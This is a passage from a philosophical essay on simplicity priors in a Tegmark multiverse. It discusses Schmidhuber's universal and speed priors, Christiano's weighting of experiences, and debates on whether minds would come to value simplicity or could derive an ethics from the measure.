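There could also be many more than 1,024 complicated structures. Suppose that of the 1,024 possible 10-bit rows, only one is a complete code, and the others are the first halves of 20-bit codes. Each of those 1,023 beginnings has 1,024 possible endings, so there are more than a million complicated structures, and together they outweigh the simple one by 1,023 to 1. A measure can therefore give each simple structure more weight than any complicated one and still give nearly all the weight to complicated ones. Since the weights can't add up to more than 1, structures beyond some length must have negligible total weight, but that length could be enormous.

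Schmidhuber's 1997 proposal is similar. He uses the universal prior, which weights each universe by the chance that a computer fed random symbols will produce its history. Random symbols are much more likely to form a given short program than a given long one, so universes with short programs get most of the weight. This solves the problem of the thousand zeros, because the instruction "keep printing zeros" takes far fewer symbols than almost any list of 20 patternless digits.

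Weights like these make the case for a shared standard fairly good. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* argues that learning is possible only in regular universes, since elsewhere the past is no guide to the future. (Regularity isn't enough. A universe of nothing but commas is perfectly regular, but nothing in it could learn.) Tegmark argues that observers need a world with some complexity, predictability and stability. He also expects the vast majority of observers to have evolved, because things that multiply tend to outnumber things that don't.

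So a typical observer would have evolved in a regular world, where finding short descriptions helped its ancestors survive. Heylighen's account of how animals come to like what is useful suggests that many such observers would enjoy finding short descriptions for its own sake.

Only part of this argument needs the multiverse. If our universe were the only one, creatures that noticed its regularities would still benefit, and they might still come to enjoy noticing them. The weights add a reason to think that minds under other laws would be in the same position, which we could not learn from frogs or starlings. But it remains just as uncertain whether minds that use short descriptions would come to love them.

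Damgaard's paper also raises the problem that a short description can specify a huge universe, because some enormous numbers have short names. Suppose adding ten bits to a universe's description reduces its weight by a factor of 1,024 but makes it a trillion times larger, with a trillion times as many inhabitants. If we multiply weight by population, the larger universe counts nearly a billion times as much as the original.

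Damgaard concludes that practically all observers would then live in gigantic universes with the simplest laws that allow observers. The simplest such universe might be an even spread of gas, where the only observers would be Boltzmann brains. These wouldn't have evolved, so the argument that evolution gives observers a taste for short descriptions wouldn't apply to them.

### A short program that contains every mind

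A more direct reason to doubt that simple worlds hold minds with simple tastes is that a very short program can run all other programs. In the one Schmidhuber describes, the first program gets every second step of the computer's time, the second gets every second remaining step, and so on.

| Program | Steps it gets |
|---|---|
| First | 1, 3, 5, 7, … |
| Second | 2, 6, 10, 14, … |
| Third | 4, 12, 20, 28, … |
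| Tenth | One in every 1,024 |

The computer keeps returning to every program on the list, so it eventually computes every moment of every computable universe. The inhabitants don't notice the pauses, because their clocks and brains stop while other programs are running. Schmidhuber concludes, as Tegmark does, that the whole collection takes less information to specify than most of its members.

Under the simplicity weights, then, one of the most heavily weighted structures would contain every computable mind. These minds include the lover of short proofs, the twin, the mind that likes rows that compress to half their length, and the mind that doesn't care. We therefore learn almost nothing about what the minds in a world enjoy from knowing that the world has a short description.

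One possible reply is that some minds in this structure are harder to find than others. To say which universe you live in, you would have to specify the number of its program, and for most universes that number is very long. So the information we saved by describing everything at once is needed again to locate anything in particular. But then we have to weight the minds inside the structure rather than the structure as a whole.

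### Weighing experiences directly

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed such weights in a 2011 post, *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*. He suggested that the probability of an experience falls exponentially with the complexity of specifying the computation that produces it. Christiano acknowledges that the programmer Wei Dai had proposed the same idea earlier.

Writing out a person's thoughts directly would take a huge number of bits. Christiano thinks it is usually shorter to give the laws of a universe and then say where in it to find them. Suppose the laws take 500 bits and the directions to the thoughts take another 300. The thoughts then have a weight of about $2^{-800}$. If the universe contains two copies of the thoughts, the weight doubles, because directions to either copy will do.

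One reader asked whether this makes experiences of simple things more probable, so that someone who tosses a coin ten times should expect ten heads more often than once in 1,024, because "ten heads" is easier to think of than a jumbled sequence. Christiano answered that the chance might be slightly higher, but not by enough to matter. He argued that the shortest way to specify the thoughts of someone who sees ten heads is still to specify the laws of the whole universe and then add how the tosses came out.

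The same goes for tastes. If the original mind and its twin are close together, it takes about as much information to locate one as the other, so their experiences have about the same weight. Christiano's proposal gives more weight to minds that are easy to locate in a simple universe, and loving simplicity doesn't make a mind easier to locate. If lovers of simplicity were typical, it would be because the processes that make minds had made more of them, so the explanation would again depend on evolution.

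All these weights also depend on the reference machine. Changing the machine changes a universe's probability by no more than a constant factor, which is why Schmidhuber said in 1997 that the choice isn't important. But if translating between two machines takes 300 bits, that factor can be as large as $2^{300}$. Minds that watch the same sequence for long enough can overcome such a factor, but we couldn't learn how many minds in other universes love short proofs from any amount of observation in our own.

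A reader of *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* objected that the constant alone can make the theory fit almost any laws of physics. When asked a similar question, Christiano replied that he had no idea how to choose a notion of complexity, and that it wasn't clear why there should be a good argument for any particular choice. Tegmark calls the dependence on a code a major concern and says there is no obvious candidate for the right code.

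The weights could also be based on computing time. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber compares weights based on short descriptions with a "speed prior", which favours universes that a computer can produce quickly. Under the speed prior, everything that takes longer than a time $t$ to compute has a combined weight of $1/t$. He regards each choice of weights as a different theory of everything.

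The speed prior has the advantage of making predictions. It implies that our universe has at most a one in 1,024 chance of lasting at least 1,024 times as long as it already has. It also implies that events that look random, such as radioactive decay, must follow a hidden pattern that a short and fast program could generate. If physicists found such a pattern, we would have some evidence about the weights and could begin to ask which minds they favour. Without such evidence, anyone who says that typical minds love simplicity is relying on a measure chosen either for other reasons or because it gives that answer.

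### Weights as degrees of care

The weights may express how much someone cares about each universe, rather than facts about the multiverse, an idea Benya (2014) discusses in *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*. On this view, all possible experiences occur, none more than any other. Most people who see an orderly world are then mistaken about it, because the complicated worlds that have looked orderly so far greatly outnumber the simple ones. But someone who cares much more about what happens in simple worlds should still act as though they live in one. They should plant seeds in spring, for example, because they mostly care about the worlds in which seeds go on growing.

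The mathematician Scott Garrabrant defended this view in the comments. He believes no weighting is the correct one, so he has to choose his own, and weighting worlds by description length feels to him closest to treating them all equally. If every mind did the same, they would share simplicity as a kind of value without first having to discover the true measure.

Wei Dai gave a reason to think that minds can't differ too much in this respect. A brain holds a finite amount of information, so it can't spread its care over the multiverse in a way that is too different from some universal prior. We can make this more exact. Let $c(x)$ be the share of its care that a mind gives to universe $x$, let $k$ be the length of a program that computes those shares, and let $K(x)$ be the description length of $x$. Then, ignoring a small constant,

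$$c(x) \le 2^{k} \times 2^{-K(x)}$$

This is because the shares of care a mind gives to different universes can serve as a code, with shorter codes for the universes it cares about more. If it gives a universe about a thousandth of its care, that universe gets a code of about ten bits. Anyone who had the mind's program could then describe the universe in about $k + 10$ bits, so its shortest description can't be longer than that.

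A mind whose program is 1,000 bits long can give a universe with a 5,000-bit description at most $2^{-4000}$ of its care, which is practically nothing. For a universe with a 500-bit description, the cap is $2^{500}$ times all the care the mind has, so the cap has no effect. A human brain holds far more than 1,000 bits, so people could disagree wildly about all but extremely complicated universes.

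The inequality also sets only a maximum, so a mind can satisfy it without caring about simple universes. For example, a mind could divide its care equally among all the universes whose histories are exactly 1,000 bits long. That rule takes very few bits to state, so the mind is well within the limit, yet nearly all of its care goes to universes without any pattern. The twin could do this without a large brain.

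Wei Dai attributed the result more to our finite brains than to a liking for simplicity. He thought they make an agent with a universal prior "look sort of reasonable to us", even though its values would be wrong by our standards. He was wary of saying that we do or should care more about simple worlds, and some other distribution of care seemed just as plausible to him. He first wanted to understand what it means for people, who have no built-in list of values, to value one thing rather than another. A reader of *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* made a similar point, saying that such a measure might only limit how much he can care about each part of the multiverse, without determining how much he should.

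Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter on Benya's post, doubted that people who say they care more about simple worlds really do. Two years earlier, he had tried to believe that he did. He argued that before these people heard of the measure problem, they would have thought every world equally important and accused anyone who favoured the simpler ones of "physics racism". He thought they would happily go back to valuing all worlds equally if someone proved that an objective measure exists and gives simpler worlds more weight. This resembles the test for final value with two equally convenient proofs. If people would drop the preference once they no longer needed it to make sense of physics, they don't seem to care about simplicity for its own sake.

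Garrabrant answered that he has only one weight for each world, and that an objective weight would replace his own. He compared this to learning that the moral code he already followed was objectively correct. He would keep following it, and the only change would be that he would expect others to follow it more.

Kokotajlo also pointed out that the same move can protect almost any belief. If the universe is large enough, someone convinced that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter has copies in solar systems where one does, and can defend the belief by caring about those copies more than the others. Kokotajlo asked whether anything in principle distinguished this from caring more about simple worlds, and Garrabrant agreed that, objectively, nothing did. Garrabrant's position is consistent, but if minds are free to choose what they care about in this way, a common choice would need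 further explanation.

Vladimir Nesov suggested in the same discussion that people expect simple patterns to continue because evolution killed off creatures that expected the opposite. He added that he was relying on his own preference for simplicity when he chose this explanation over one about magic in weird worlds. His suggestion would explain why evolved minds share a way of predicting things, which is much less than sharing a final value.

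It would also be hard to tell whether two minds gave universes the same weights. An agent choosing between actions multiplies the value of each outcome by the weight of the universe it occurs in. If one mind gives a universe a weight of 1/4 and an outcome there a value of 8, and another gives them 1/2 and 4, both arrive at 2. If their products match like this everywhere, the two minds will always make the same choices. The discussion of *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* concludes that changing the reference machine amounts to changing what the agent values.

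Minds that agreed on every weight could still have nothing else in common. The same post describes an agent that wants as many gliders as possible. Gliders are small patterns that crawl across the grid in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. The agent weights every universe in the multiverse by simplicity, searches each one for anything that follows the rules of the Game of Life, and tries to fill whatever it finds with gliders. Another agent could use the same weights and try to remove gliders.

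The post contains one argument, about patience, that shared weights could bring different values closer together. Suppose an agent cares half as much about each moment as about the one before. By the millionth moment, its concern should have shrunk to $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. But if every possible history exists, another universe begins in the state ours will reach at the millionth moment, and the agent cares about the start of that one. Specifying "begin at moment 1,000,000" takes perhaps 30 extra bits, so the agent's actual concern for what happens then is closer to $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion. Impatient and patient minds would therefore both care about the distant future, though they might want completely different things to happen in it.

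### From what exists to how to live

Some people have tried to derive an ethics from the claim that everything exists. Damgaard argues that in an endless multiverse every possible life occurs again and again. If consciousness has its source at the centre of all existence, someone whose life is almost the same as yours is you "for all intents and purposes". So is someone whose life differs slightly from that person's, and so on, until the chain reaches everybody. Damgaard concludes that you should live as if you were going to live all the possible lives in your universe, including those of everyone your actions affect. Even a complete egoist would then have reason to care about others as much as a utilitarian does, and also reason not to sacrifice too much for them, since they will have to live your life too.

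The chain is the weak part of the argument. A heap of sand is still a heap after losing one grain, but not after losing all of them. Similarly, many small differences between lives can add up to a different person.

The principle also doesn't settle whether minds would share standards. It requires considering everyone's life from the inside, but doesn't specify which lives are good. If the twin expects to live the original mind's life at some point, it is unclear whether it should now prefer the coin tosses it loves or the zeros it will love then. And a mind that cares only about staples, and not even about its own future experiences, has no self-interest for Damgaard to extend to others.

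Others might draw the opposite conclusion, that nothing we do matters. If all structures exist and never change, you help a stranger in one world and someone just like you walks past in another, and you can't add or remove either world. In the discussion of *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, Christiano in effect answers that the result of a given way of thinking is a logical fact, and that he can control such facts to the extent that they depend on his thoughts. By choosing well, he helps determine how much weight good experiences have, although he can't change which structures exist.

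Christiano makes these weights the first step in a morality. He says he cares only about experiences and has a natural sense of which mixtures of them he would rather have. He hopes to apply that sense to the experiences of all observers, weighted by their probability, and to act so that the whole mixture is as desirable as possible. But the measure supplies only the proportions in the mixture. His preference for one mixture over another comes, as he says, from biology, so a mind with a different biology could use the same measure and rank the mixtures differently.

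Likewise, a fact about typical minds does not by itself show what is good. Suppose a solution to the measure problem showed that minds that love short descriptions have 99% of the weight. The twin could agree with every line of the calculation and still prefer coin tosses. To show that the twin was making a mistake, we would need a further premise, such as that every mind ought to like what most minds like. Few lovers of short proofs would accept that premise if most minds turned out to prefer coin tosses, because it would mean that they ought to like coin tosses too.
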